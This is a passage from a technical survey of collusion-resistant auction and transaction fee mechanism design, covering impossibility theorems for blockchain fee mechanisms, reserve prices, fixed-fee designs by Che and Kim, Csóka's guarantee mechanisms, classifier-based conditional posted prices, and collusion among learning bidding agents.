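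Side-contract-proofness therefore protects users outside the coalition, while off-chain-agreement-proofness only rules out the whole group taking value from the blockchain, for example by getting it to burn less. *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Gafni and Yaish, 2024) illustrates the difference with a third-price auction among bidders with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Under honest bidding, the producer and the middle bidder together receive 0.25. If the middle bidder bids 2, it wins and still pays only 0.25, so the pair receives 0.5. The deal takes the item from the bidder who values it most and lowers the whole group's payoff from 1 to 0.5, but it doesn't violate off-chain-agreement-proofness.

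Among truthful mechanisms, side-contract-proofness for coalitions of every size implies the global version, which implies off-chain-agreement-proofness. Resistance to deals with a single user is not enough. Chung and colleagues describe an auction that charges a fixed price, halves it when there are more than ten bids, and burns all payments. If ten users each value a slot at 1 and the price is 1, nobody gains. One fake bid lowers the price to 0.5, so the ten users gain 5 in total and pay 0.5 for the fake bid. A single user who added the fake bid alone would save 0.5 but pay 0.5 for it.

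### The impossibility theorems

The requirements look modest one by one, but several combinations leave only the trivial mechanism, which never confirms a transaction.

| Theorem | Requirements | Space in the block | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Shi | User incentive compatible and 1-side-contract-proof | Unlimited | Mechanisms that pay the producer nothing |
| Chung and Shi | The same | Limited | The trivial mechanism |
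| Chung and colleagues | User and miner incentive compatible, globally side-contract-proof | Limited | The trivial mechanism |
| Chung and colleagues | Truthful, user and miner incentive compatible, off-chain-agreement-proof | Limited | The trivial mechanism |
| Gafni and Yaish | Deterministic, user and miner incentive compatible, proof against off-chain agreements with one user | One slot | The trivial mechanism |

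All but the last theorem also cover mechanisms that use randomness.

Limited block space matters because a simple mechanism works when there is room for everyone. Under Ethereum's EIP-1559 rules, the burned base fee works like a fixed price when everyone willing to pay it fits in the block, and the mechanism meets all the requirements. When demand exceeds the space, users compete by adding tips for the producer, and the mechanism becomes a first-price auction. Chung and colleagues found that 5,840 of the 256,595 blocks Ethereum produced between January 1 and February 5, 2024, or about 2.3 percent, were full.

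Under Chung and Shi's theorem, the producer's revenue must be zero. If truthful bidding is best for a user, a tiny change in the user's bid costs the user almost nothing. If that change noticeably raised the producer's revenue, the two would make it and share the gain. So the producer's revenue cannot depend on any user's bid, and it stays the same if the bids are lowered to zero one at a time. Revenue has to be zero when all the bids are zero, so it was also zero at the original bids.

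When block space is limited, even a mechanism that pays the producer nothing is not collusion-proof. Suppose it confirms a bid of 5 in some block. Now suppose there are more additional users than slots, each with a value slightly above 5. The mechanism must leave at least one of them out. That user can bid 5 and ask the producer to build the original block with this bid in place of the old one. The user gains, and the producer loses nothing because the mechanism pays it nothing in either case.

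Chung and colleagues' proof for deterministic mechanisms uses the global version of side-contract-proofness. Let $m$ be the largest number of transactions the mechanism ever confirms.

1. The highest bids must win. Otherwise two users could swap bids, and the slot would go to someone who values it more.
2. The amount burned can depend only on how many transactions the mechanism confirms. If two blocks confirmed the same number but burned different amounts, the group would always imitate the cheaper one, using fake bids where necessary.
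3. If more than $m$ users have very high values, the mechanism must confirm $m$ of them, or the group would gain by imitating a block that does.
4. User incentive compatibility requires each winner to pay the lowest bid that would still have won, which is the bid in place $m+1$.
5. The producer can insert a fake bid just below the lowest winning one. Every winner then pays more while the amount burned stays the same, so the producer gains. This violates miner incentive compatibility.

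The theorem on off-chain-agreement-proofness needs truthfulness as a separate premise because the definition allows users to follow one bidding rule when acting alone and another when acting as a group. Chung and colleagues use this in a contrived, impractical mechanism that charges nothing but meets every requirement in the theorem except truthfulness. Users acting alone submit numbers below 1, and the mechanism allocates slots by lottery if there are too many users. A coordinated group submits numbers of 1 or more, and the mechanism then serves the users with the highest values.

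Gafni and Yaish describe exactly which deterministic mechanisms for a single slot resist off-chain agreements with one user. The slot goes to the highest bidder if that bid is at least some minimum $r$, and the mechanism burns exactly $r$. Only the payment is left to choose:

$$p = \max(r,\ \text{second-highest bid}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = f(\text{highest bid}) \ge r$$

User incentive compatibility requires the first form, which is a second-price auction with a burned minimum. Miner incentive compatibility requires the second, where $f$ never decreases and losing bids have no effect, so fake bids are useless. A first-price auction with a burned minimum has this form. No mechanism that ever sells the slot has both forms, but a designer can choose either one.

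Gafni and Yaish prove that with randomized mechanisms, for some values, a lone user and the producer together get at most 84.2 percent of what the slot is worth to the user. Chung and colleagues' theorem, proved independently at about the same time, rules out even a mechanism with a modest loss, because it leaves only the trivial mechanism, whose efficiency is zero.

### Premises that can give way

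*Bayesian Mechanism Design for Blockchain Transaction Fee Allocation* (2022) points out that these theorems assume users know all the other bids, so honest bidding has to be best whatever those bids are. Gafni and Yaish cite several mechanisms that avoid the impossibility by requiring honest bidding to be best only on average, given other users' likely values.

Another premise is that a fake bid costs nothing unless the mechanism confirms it. Chung and Shi argue that this understates the cost of cheating on a blockchain like Bitcoin, where a bid can't be withdrawn and the bidder may have to pay if a later block confirms it. Once they include this cost, they can construct a mechanism that satisfies user and miner incentive compatibility and side-contract-proofness for coalitions of any chosen size.

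Cryptography that prevents the producer from tampering with the inclusion rule also helps. According to Chung and colleagues, it makes side-contract-proofness possible with one colluding user, but not with two or more.

The definitions are not demanding enough in one respect. Landis and Schwartzbach object that the definitions cover only a limited class of contracts, which excludes commitments like the one behind the lottery scheme.

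### When the seller threatens to exclude bidders

A producer can also profit without colluding in the usual sense. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) considers a producer who announces that it will exclude anyone who does not pay it an extra fee outside the mechanism. Under EIP-1559 without congestion, the producer earns nothing by following the rules, so the threat is profitable if even one user pays. The threat breaks none of the requirements above, because the fee moves money from users to the producer without increasing their total payoff.

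Suppose users' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is room for everyone, and the official price is 0.5, all of it burned. The producer earns the most by charging an extra fee of 0.25. Users with values above 0.75 pay it, and users with values between 0.5 and 0.75 drop out. The producer then earns 0.0625 per user on average.

Ganesh and colleagues call a mechanism off-chain influence-proof if the producer cannot earn more by running an auction of its own on the side. Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025), in *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, show which mechanisms qualify. Their answer treats the burned money as the producer's cost of serving a user. In the example, if the mechanism burns $B$ per transaction, a producer free to choose any total price $q$ would maximize $(q - B)(1 - q)$, which gives

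$$q = \frac{1 + B}{2}$$

The producer has no reason to interfere if the official price $p$ already equals the price it would choose, so the mechanism must burn $B = 2p - 1$. At a price of 0.5 it should burn nothing, and at 0.75 it should burn 0.5. At a price below 0.5 no burn works, because the producer would want to charge more even if nothing were burned.

For other distributions of values, the right burn for a fixed price is $\varphi(p)$, where

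$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)}$$

is what economists call the virtual value. Here $F(v)$ is the probability that a user's value is at most $v$, and $f$ is the density. The general theorem imagines the producer as a customer who values serving each user at that user's virtual value and pays the burned amount. A mechanism is influence-proof if and only if this imaginary customer could never gain by misreporting those values.

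If the mechanism must also be incentive compatible for users and the producer, use no randomness and work without encrypted bids, the only options are fixed prices with the right burn. These need unlimited space and advance knowledge of how users' values are distributed. The 2025 paper also finds randomized mechanisms that work with limited space when values have an upper bound, but it describes the construction as complex and probably impractical. In the same setting, it constructs randomized mechanisms that are globally side-contract-proof and still pay the producer, which the theorems above rule out when values are unbounded.

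As an alternative, the 2024 paper proposes a second-price auction with encrypted bids. The producer sets a minimum price before anyone decrypts the bids, so it can pursue revenue openly without giving users a reason to misreport.

Even with unlimited block space, only the trivial mechanism can be incentive compatible for users and the producer, influence-proof, and resistant to side contracts with one user. Chung and Shi's theorem helps explain why, since a mechanism that resists such contracts pays the producer nothing, and the producer therefore gains from any fee it can extract by threats. The designer has to decide which danger is greater. Side-contract-proofness protects against partners who trust each other and know each other's values, such as an exchange that produces blocks and also sends its own transactions, while influence-proofness protects against a producer who deals with strangers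 and has to guess what they would pay.

### Auctions with an honest seller

Most of these theorems do not apply to a government that sells licences or a platform that follows its own rules. The theorems by Chung and colleagues and by Gafni and Yaish require miner incentive compatibility, which is unnecessary when the seller is honest. Without that requirement, the second-price auction meets the remaining ones. Chung and Shi's theorem does not require miner incentive compatibility, but it applies only if the seller is willing to make a deal with a bidder.

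However, passing the off-chain-agreement test is of little use to such a seller. The test counts revenue as a transfer within the group, so it does not detect a bribe that eliminates the revenue. First-price auctions also pass, even though bribes reduce their revenue too.

The reasoning behind Chung and Shi's theorem still applies when a second bidder replaces the producer. Suppose a deterministic auction of one item is 2-truthful, and consider how bidder A's bid affects bidder B. If A could change its bid to help B without affecting its own result, the pair would do so and share the gain. At the bid where A starts to win, A is indifferent between winning and losing, so B's payoff cannot jump there either. B's payoff therefore does not depend on A's bid, so B faces a fixed price. By the same argument, so does A. If both value the item at more than their prices, both should win, but there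 is only one item. The seller can avoid this conflict only by choosing one bidder in advance and offering the item to nobody else.

Gafni and Yaish derive a similar mechanism in a different way. When they allow rules that treat bidders differently, the mechanism that meets their requirements sets a fixed, burned price for one named bidder.

With enough items for everyone, the conflict disappears and a fixed price is fully collusion-proof. Kudva and colleagues show that when items are scarce and a fixed-price seller chooses at random among everyone who bids enough, colluders can all bid above the price to improve their chances, then pass the items to the members who value them most. The seller's revenue stays the same, but honest bidders may be worse off. In the VCG mechanism, which for identical items charges every winner the highest losing bid, colluders bid less. Honest bidders do at least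 as well as they would without collusion, but the seller may lose revenue.

Off-chain influence is not a problem for an honest seller, because the seller keeps the payments and can set its own minimum price. It could become a problem where one company writes the rules and another runs the auction for it.

Laffont and Martimort's definition gives an honest seller more options, because colluders who hide information from each other can make fewer contracts. Gafni and Yaish cite work by Che and Kim on auctions that maximize revenue despite such collusion, although the seller must know who the colluders are.

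### What the definitions leave out when agents learn

All of these definitions concern whether someone can gain by departing from honest play in a single auction. They barely address actions that leave the actor's own payoff unchanged, and learning agents can drift among such actions. The low-value agent in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price simulations drifted this way, and the seller lost revenue without any side arrangement.

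Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, address ties that harm other users. In a second-price auction, the losing bidder with a value of 0.5 can bid 0.9 at no cost to itself, which raises the winner's price from 0.5 to 0.9. They call a mechanism rational-harm-proof if nobody can hurt an honest participant without also hurting themselves. For blocks with limited space and a single producer, they prove that four properties cannot all hold:

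- user incentive compatibility
- miner incentive compatibility
- rational-harm-proofness against the producer and one user acting together
- positive revenue for the producer

Any three of them can. But this definition would not have protected the seller in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, because it does not count a user's effect on the producer's revenue as harm.

2-truthfulness is the most useful of these standards for payments between learning agents. In a deterministic auction that meets it, no bidder's payoff depends on another's bid, so a user gains nothing by paying a rival's agent, whatever algorithm that agent uses. Off-chain-agreement-proofness does not guarantee this, since the first-price and second-price auctions both meet it.

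A mechanism that meets Laffont and Martimort's standard when agents first meet may no longer be collusion-proof after 100,000 rounds. The standard assumes that colluders don't know each other's values, but agents that meet often can infer a good deal about those values from each other's bids, or from how a rival's agent responds to payments.

Repetition also undermines the reason for concentrating on deals with the producer. Ganesh and colleagues' 2024 model, like most of this theory, covers a single block and a producer who doesn't plan beyond it. Users who send only occasional transactions may find it hard to organize. But advertising agents keep meeting many of the same rivals, so they can find partners and, over time, build arrangements that no test of a single auction would detect.

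## Mechanisms that keep their revenue when bidders collude

A seller can tolerate collusion that doesn't reduce its revenue. Protecting revenue is easier than ensuring that bidders gain nothing from side payments. With a single item, the seller could ensure that only by choosing its customer in advance. The simplest way to protect revenue is to set a fixed price. More complex mechanisms can earn more by exploiting what colluders don't know about each other, but learning agents may discover this information.

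### Posted prices

A posted price is a fixed price that the seller sets in advance. If the seller has enough of the good for everyone, as with software licences, a posted price gives users no reason to pay each other.

*Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) studies a buyer who wants identical units from suppliers whose costs rise with each extra unit. It shows that if suppliers can exchange both money and units, the only deterministic mechanisms that no group can profitably manipulate pay every supplier the same fixed price per unit, apart from lump sums. If one supplier's report could change another's payoff, the second would bribe the first. If two suppliers faced different prices, the one with the higher price would sell the other's units as its own.

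A buyer can safely let the price depend on how many suppliers are willing to sell only if the suppliers cannot pay each other. Suppose two suppliers can each make one unit, at costs of 3 and 6.5, and the buyer offers each of them 6 if both accept but only 4 if one drops out. Without a side payment, the second supplier drops out and the first earns 1. If the first instead pays the second 1 to stay in, the first earns 2 and the second earns 0.5.

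The buyer gives up control over quantity in return for this protection. At a fixed price, it may get more units than it needs, or none.

When items are scarce, colluders can crowd out honest bidders by overbidding, though revenue stays the same. Suppose 20 honest bidders and 90 colluders want 10 items, and half of each group value an item above the price. If everyone is truthful, the honest bidders make 10 of the 55 claims. If every colluder claims an item, they make 10 of 100, so their share falls by 45 percent. In general, if $n$ honest bidders and $c$ colluders each have a probability $q$ of valuing the item above the price, a bound by Kudva and colleagues implies that a large group of colluders cuts what honest bidders receive to about

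$$\frac{q(n+c)}{qn+c}$$

of its normal level.

Scarcity also gives bidders a reason to pay each other. If two bidders value a single item at 0.9 and 0.6 and the price is 0.5, a coin toss decides who gets it. Their expected gains are 0.2 and 0.05. If the first pays the second 0.1 to stay out, their gains rise to 0.3 and 0.1. The seller still receives 0.5, and the item always goes to the bidder who values it more.

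The assumption that the price stays fixed is the one most likely to fail with learning agents. If the seller lowers its price after slow sales, each purchase affects what everyone pays later. Agents can then gain by holding back purchases, and users again have a reason to pay rivals to hold back.

### Reserve prices

A reserve price is a minimum bid. In a second-price auction, colluders can lower the price to the reserve but no further, so a bribe saves the winner at most the difference between the second-highest value and the reserve.

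Pavlov (2008), in *Auction design in the presence of collusion*, uses an example with one item and two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without collusion, the best reserve is 0.5, which brings in 5/12, or about 0.417. If the bidders collude efficiently, they buy the item at the reserve $R$ whenever at least one of them values it above $R$. Revenue is then

$$R\,(1 - R^2)$$

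This is largest at $R = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.577, where it equals 0.385. Without a reserve, the seller would earn nothing.

A posted price of 0.577 would also bring in 0.385, since an auction with a reserve works like a posted price when bidders collude perfectly. If the bidders compete, the auction earns more, 0.410.

A reserve of 0.577 earns about 0.010 more than a reserve of 0.5 if the bidders collude and about 0.007 less if they do not. A seller choosing between the two should prefer 0.577 if it thinks collusion is at least 40 percent likely.

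Collusion lowers revenue more when more bidders take part, because competition among them would have raised the price more. With five bidders, the best reserve price under collusion is about 0.70 and revenue is 13 percent lower than without collusion, compared with 8 percent lower for two bidders.

To choose a good reserve, the seller must know how bidders' values are distributed. If it estimates those values from past bids, and the losing agents were paid to bid zero, its estimates and its reserve will be too low. Bidders would find it harder to distort evidence from outside the auction, such as what advertisers pay elsewhere.

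### Selling the whole problem to the bidders

Che and Kim (2006) show in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* that a seller can often avoid losing any revenue to collusion. In their approach, which they call "selling the firm", the bidders together owe the seller a fixed amount, so whatever they do afterwards affects only themselves.

In one example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each knows only its own cost. In a second-price procurement auction, the lower bidder does the job and receives the higher bid, so the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, the losing supplier bids 1, so the buyer pays 1.

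Che and Kim change who pays whom. The lower bidder still does the job, but the buyer pays a fixed 2/3 to the losing bidder, which then pays the winner its bid. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost $\theta$ bids

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\theta}{3}$$

Suppose the costs are 0.3 and 0.6, so the bids are 0.6 and 0.7. The first supplier does the job, receives 0.6 from the second and gains 0.3. The second receives 0.667 from the buyer and keeps 0.067. Averaged over the rival's possible costs, each supplier's gain is the same as in a second-price auction without collusion.

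The suppliers together always receive 2/3 and bear the cost of whichever one does the job. They could gain only by giving the job to the cheaper supplier, which the auction already does. The buyer could also hire a consortium for 2/3 and let it run its own auction. This suggests offering a shared operator one fixed price instead of treating its clients as competitors.

### Why the colluders' ignorance matters

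Colluders have more reason to interfere when the seller's best mechanism is deliberately inefficient. In the auction with two bidders and a reserve of 0.5, the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. Pavlov describes a version of Che and Kim's design with the same outcome. The bidders pay fixed fees totalling 5/12 and then bid against each other, with all further payments passing between them. If neither bids, nobody gets the item. But once they have paid the fees, the bidders would jointly prefer that one of them always gets it.

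The organizer of a side contract would have to find out the bidders' values to arrange this. A bidder with a high value can pretend to have a lower one, so the contract must leave it enough gain to make honesty worthwhile. Economists call this gain an information rent, and the calculation below shows why the organizer cannot afford it.

| Expected amounts, both bidders together | Item unsold if both values are below 0.5 | Item always used |
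|---|---|---|
| Value to the winner | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| Fixed fees | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Left for the bidders | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| Information rents required | 0.167 | 0.333 |

Using the item every time would leave the organizer 0.083 short. Che and Kim show more generally that if the fixed amount is the most the seller could earn without collusion, any other outcome would require more in rents than the bidders have left.

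If the bidders already knew each other's values, the organizer would not need to pay rents, and the bidders could use the item every time. The seller's revenue would still be 5/12, so nothing bidders learn after joining can reduce it.

The mechanism can fail if suppliers learn each other's costs before deciding whether to join. A supplier with a cost of 0.9 joins the procurement auction because it expects a small average gain of 0.005. If it knew that its rival's cost was 0.95, it would see that the two of them would be paid 0.667 for a job that would cost them at least 0.9.

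### Risk and the other premises

If those two suppliers joined anyway, they would bid 0.8 and about 0.817. The winner would lose 0.1 on the job, and the other would pay out 0.133 more than it received. Risk-averse suppliers would want compensation for the risk of such losses, and suppliers short of cash might be unable to pay. Che and Kim's result assumes risk neutrality for this reason. A no-regret agent fits the assumption fairly well, because its performance is measured by average payoff over many rounds. Its user may not be risk-neutral, especially if the user has a daily budget.

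If bidders' values are correlated, as when several advertisers want to reach the same customer, the method generally works with three or more bidders but not with two. If values are independent and only some bidders collude, the seller needs to identify just two cartel members. The mechanism makes those two bear the risk in the seller's revenue and protects everyone else from what the cartel does.

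Learning agents might never settle on the equilibrium bids. The buyer would still pay the same amount, so the design also protects the buyer from tacit collusion. However, the job could go to the wrong supplier, and a user whose agent kept losing money would eventually leave.

### Collusion before joining

Pavlov considers bidders who can collude on whether to join. If they tell each other their values first, they refuse to pay the fixed fees whenever both values are below 5/12. Expected revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.344, which is less than the 0.385 that a plain reserve price of 0.577 would raise. In the procurement example, the suppliers refuse to join whenever both costs exceed 2/3, which happens one time in nine. A buyer who values the job at 3 then loses about 0.26 on average, not much less than the 0.33 it would lose to collusion in a second-price auction.

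Pavlov proposes a different mechanism for the two-bidder auction:

- A bidder who stays out gets nothing and pays nothing.
- If only one bidder takes part, it gets the item and pays the seller 5/9.
- If both take part, the higher bidder gets the item and pays its bid to the other, who pays the seller 5/9.

In equilibrium, bidders with values above 0.5 take part and bid $\theta/3 + 13/36$, where $\theta$ is now the bidder's value. Bidders with values of 1 and 0.6 bid about 0.694 and 0.561. The first gains 0.306, and the second receives 0.694, pays 0.556 and keeps 0.139. The seller collects 5/9 in three quarters of auctions, so average revenue is again 5/12.

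The bidders would earn slightly more in total if they bought the item only when one of them valued it above 5/9. But bidders with high values would veto this plan. A bidder with a value of 1 expects 0.375 from the auction and only about 0.360 from a side contract that carries out the plan and splits the proceeds evenly. Every bidder with a value above about 0.53 would be worse off under the contract, while those with lower values would gain. The organizer can't compensate only the bidders who would be worse off, because anyone can claim a high value.

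The seller keeps its full revenue under collusion only if its best auction without collusion would leave the item unsold often enough. For two bidders with values spread evenly between $a$ and $a+1$, this holds when $a$ is at most about 0.63. If values lie between 10 and 11, the seller would always sell and earn 10.33 without collusion. Under collusion, the best mechanism Pavlov finds with a single price for both bidders earns about 10.10. Setting different prices and offering a lottery adds less than 0.01. The best posted price would earn about 10.02.

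*Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (Che and Kim, 2009) reaches similar conclusions for a wider range of cartels. The seller can also keep full revenue if at least one bidder is outside the cartel, or if there are several cartels. When none of these conditions holds, the paper's 2007 version finds that in the best auction, the seller sometimes refuses to sell to the colluders.

These papers assume that a cartel can enforce its agreements. For cartels that cannot, *Collusion via information sharing* suggests designing the auction so that bidders profit more from breaking any collusive plan than from following it.

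### When agents can work out each other's values

Agents that can read each other's code may know each other's values before they decide whether to join, and others could infer them from past bids. Two such bidders can act as a single buyer whose value is the higher of their two values. The seller can do no better than offer that buyer a fixed price, so its revenue cannot exceed 0.385.

| Seller's revenue, two bidders with values between 0 and 1 | No collusion | Collusion after joining, values private | Collusion before joining, values known |
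|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, no reserve | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-price auction, reserve 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Second-price auction, reserve 0.577 | 0.410 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Posted price of 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Fixed fees totalling 5/12 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.344 |
| Pavlov's mechanism | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.384 |

Pavlov's mechanism looks like the best choice in this example. While values are private, it earns full revenue even if the bidders collude before joining. Once the values are known, it earns only 0.001 less than the maximum. But these figures are for equilibrium play, and a learning agent would find the mechanism much harder to learn than a reserve price.

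A seller could also try to restore the original timing by covering a year of auctions with one contract. Bidders would then have to join before they knew most of their values, and their gains and losses would partly average out over the year. But lasting differences between bidders would still be visible in advance, so a group that expected a poor year could refuse to sign.

### Guaranteed payoffs

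In the fixed-fee design, the bidders as a group guarantee the seller's income. *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, by Csóka, Liu and colleagues, extends the guarantee to every participant who reports truthfully. Each such agent secures a minimum expected payoff whatever the others do, and these minimums add up to the highest total payoff the group can achieve.

The mechanism in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) chooses the decision that is best for the group given the reports. It processes the reports one at a time and calculates how each one changes the other agents' expected payoffs. In one example, a report by Blue raises Red's expected payoff by $15 and lowers Green's by $5, so Red pays Blue $15 and Blue pays Green $5. The older AGV mechanism also gives Blue the net $10 but collects it in equal shares from all the other agents. Safronov's *Coalition-proof full efficient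 implementation* likewise replaces these shared payments with direct compensation between each pair of agents.

*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026) gives an example with three agents considering a joint project. Each is equally likely to gain 10 from it or lose 6, and knows only its own result. The project is worthwhile if at least two would gain. The highest expected total is 9, and each agent's guarantee is 3. The table gives an honest agent's payoff, including transfers, when the mechanism averages over the possible orders of processing.

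| What the other two report | Honest agent who would lose 6 | Honest agent who would gain 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would gain | −4 | 10 | 3 |
| One would gain | −3 | 9 | 3 |
| Neither would gain | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose one agent would lose 6, another would gain 10, and both claim they would gain. Under AGV, the false claim raises their combined payoff from 1 to 6 if the third agent reports a loss, and from 3 to 4 if it reports a gain. With pairwise compensation, the false claim lowers their combined payoff from 3 to 2 in the first case and from 5 to 4 in the second.

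The general argument is short. Let $C_i$ be agent $i$'s guarantee and $W$ the highest possible expected total. If everyone outside a coalition $S$ reports truthfully, the coalition can expect at most

$$W - \sum_{j\notin S} C_j \;=\; \sum_{i\in S} C_i$$

which its members could have secured by being honest.

A seller can earn revenue by adding a fixed participation fee, which does not affect anyone's incentive to be honest. The fee has the same weakness as in Che and Kim's design, because bidders who share information beforehand can jointly refuse to take part.

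Suppose each agent gets a new, independent value every round and counts "always report truthfully" among the fixed policies it measures regret against. A no-regret agent then earns at least its guarantee on average. Since the guarantees add up to the maximum, each agent earns exactly its guarantee. A user cannot do better by paying rivals, because the rivals' agents could still report truthfully, keep their guarantees and collect the payments as well. The mechanism is therefore stable in the sense of the payment game.

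This reasoning requires risk neutrality, independent values, and that each agent's latest information stay secret until the agent reports it. Csóka notes that the exact result fails if values are even slightly dependent.

Suppose a leak in the three-agent example lets two agents learn the third's result before they report. When all three would lose from the project, one of the pair claims a gain. The project still does not go ahead, but the third agent pays the pair 3. When all three would gain, one of the pair claims a loss. The project still goes ahead, but the third agent pays the pair 1. Each case occurs an eighth of the time, so the pair expects a total of 6.5 instead of 6, and the third agent, which reports honestly, expects 2.5 instead of 3. Such a leak could occur if agents run on the same model or can read each other's code. A seller with a fixed fee would lose nothing at first,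 but honest users would have a reason to leave.

### Guarantees when the designer lacks prior knowledge

In the original version, the designer must also know how each agent's values are distributed. Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, removes this requirement by having players first report their own distributions and later their actual values. The guarantees are lower in return. Each player can secure a "fair floor", which is what it would expect if all $n$ players had its distribution, reported honestly and shared the gains equally. For values spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, the floor is

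$$\frac{a + nb}{n(n+1)}$$

In Csóka's example, one player's value for an item lies between 2 and 14, another's lies between 5 and 11, and a third's is always 8. Their guaranteed minimum payoffs are about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67. These add up to 9.5, or about 96 percent of the value of the best possible allocation, which is about 9.94. Players may still lie about their distributions, but none will accept less than its guaranteed minimum, which limits how much value is lost when they lie.

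Another version works without money when the players divide items over many rounds. It keeps virtual accounts between each pair of players and excludes a player who overdraws one. Over $T$ rounds, the first player's guarantee is

$$3.67\,T - 10.26\sqrt{T}\,\ln T - 13.25$$

That comes to 2.72 per round over 10,000 rounds, but 3.52 over a million. An advertising agent could play a million rounds, but a supplier bidding once a month could not.

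For repeated allocation of a single item, Csóka also compares the floors with what any mechanism could achieve. If each player must receive a preset share of the items, no mechanism can give every player more than 1.147 times its floor, so the floors are within a factor of 0.872 of the best possible result. Without preset shares, the factor is 0.779.

These versions divide value among the players but do not raise revenue. A seller could charge an entry fee, but without knowing the distributions, it wouldn't know how much players would pay. For projects where a buyer must also choose its team, Csóka uses a first-price tender. In this tender, colluders do no better by posing as rivals than by entering openly as one consortium. They can still gain by forming the consortium, so collusion over the terms of entry remains a problem.

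### Prices that depend on who seems to be colluding

Kudva and colleagues propose the conditional posted price, a mechanism that uses a classifier to predict which bidders are colluding. The seller has $r$ identical items, and each bidder wants one.

1. The classifier flags the bidders it suspects and treats the rest as honest.
2. The mechanism sets a single price using only the lower bids of the presumed honest bidders.
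3. It sells at that price to presumed honest bidders who bid more, choosing at random if there are too many.
4. It offers any remaining items to the flagged bidders at the same price.

To set the price, the mechanism first examines all the presumed honest bids except the $r$ highest. The price must be at least as high as every bid examined. The mechanism can stop there or examine the lowest remaining bid, which rules that bidder out as a winner. It might do this if a higher price would leave more items for flagged bidders with high values. Either way, no honest bidder can lower the price it pays by changing its own bid. If the classifier flags nobody, the seller can choose a price that gives the same result as the VCG mechanism.

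With a perfect classifier, even the colluders do best by bidding truthfully. Their bids cannot change the price, and honest bidders choose first, so the colluders cannot crowd them out.

The classifier's mistakes differ in how much harm they do. A colluder it misses can bid low to reduce the price, but if it correctly recognizes at least $r+1$ honest bidders, the price cannot fall below the $(r+1)$-th highest of their bids. An honest bidder it wrongly flags has to wait with the colluders, who can crowd that bidder out by overbidding.

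Suppose there are two items, and the classifier correctly recognizes three honest bidders with values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. However many colluders it misses, the price will be at least 0.5. But if it wrongly flags a fourth honest bidder with a value of 0.95, the person who values the item most may get nothing. Kudva and colleagues prove that wrongly flagging $m$ honest bidders lowers the worst-case guarantee on total value by at most

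$$m\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ h - k)\right]$$

where $h$ is the highest value among those bidders, and $k$ is the $(r+1)$-th highest among the honest bidders it recognized. The number of missed colluders adds no such penalty. When in doubt, the classifier should therefore treat a bidder as honest.

Kudva and colleagues simulated auctions of 10 items among 110 bidders, of whom between 10 and 90 percent colluded. They measured revenue, total value and the value honest bidders received, and compared each with its level in a VCG auction without collusion. The table gives the worst result across all three measures and all levels of collusion.

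| Mechanism | Values spread evenly | Exponentially distributed values |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional posted price, coin-toss classifier | 80% | 57% |
| VCG mechanism | 49% | 39% |
| Ordinary posted price | 24% | 38% |

A classifier that tosses a coin for each bidder provides no information, so the results in the first row come from the mechanism's design alone. About half of the honest bidders keep their priority, and the price still depends partly on their bids. With perfect classification and 90 percent of bidders colluding, revenue was at least 93 percent of the benchmark for evenly spread values and 80 percent for exponentially distributed ones.

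The mechanism has drawbacks even when the classifier is right. The seller needs to know how values are distributed to choose the price well, and because the mechanism chooses randomly among qualifying bidders, an item can go to someone who values it less than another bidder does.

With learning agents, the classifier is the weakest part of the mechanism. In the simulations, a bidder's chance of colluding depended on its size, which it could not change. A classifier that relies on bids would give agents a reason to change their bids, because flagged bidders lose their place in the queue. Over many rounds, colluding agents could learn which bidding patterns avoid being flagged. An honest agent that always loses may drift to low bids, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, and look like a bribed bidder. Flagging it would be a worse mistake than missing a colluder. Records of who operates each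 agent are harder to disguise than bids, but they would reveal only shared operators, not payments between independent users.

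## Rules for the algorithms and for the channels between them

If a seller can't redesign its auction, it or a regulator could still restrict how the bidders' software agents learn, audit their data, penalize collusive conduct, or monitor payments between them. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from markets where firms set prices or quantities, and some of the conclusions change when rivals can pay each other.

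### Agents that avoid dominated actions

Requiring agents to have no regret would not be enough to prevent high prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, by Noam Nisan and Emmanuel Zerah, describes two no-regret sellers that reach arbitrarily high prices. They usually both charge the same high price and occasionally both charge a far higher one, just often enough that each price brings in half of their profit. A seller that switched to one fixed price could at most double the profit it makes at one of these prices and would lose almost all the profit it makes at the other, so neither seller has regret.

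Nisan and Zerah propose a different requirement. Let $r^s(a)$ be the payoff that action $a$ would have earned in round $s$. Action $a$ is $\delta$-dominated by round $t$ if, for some other action $a'$,

$$\left|\{s \le t : r^s(a) \ge r^s(a')\}\right| \ \le\ \delta t$$

An action $a$ is $\delta$-dominated by $a'$ if it has done as well as $a'$ in at most a small share $\delta$ of the rounds. An agent is domination-avoiding if it almost never plays such actions. Formally, for every $\epsilon$ there is a $\delta$ such that, over a long enough run, the agent plays $\delta$-dominated actions at most a share $\epsilon$ of the time.

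This requirement is mild, because the agent has to give up an action only if another has beaten it nearly every time. All mean-based agents meet it, as do all agents with no swap regret (which are never mean-based) and exponential weights with a learning rate that shrinks over time.

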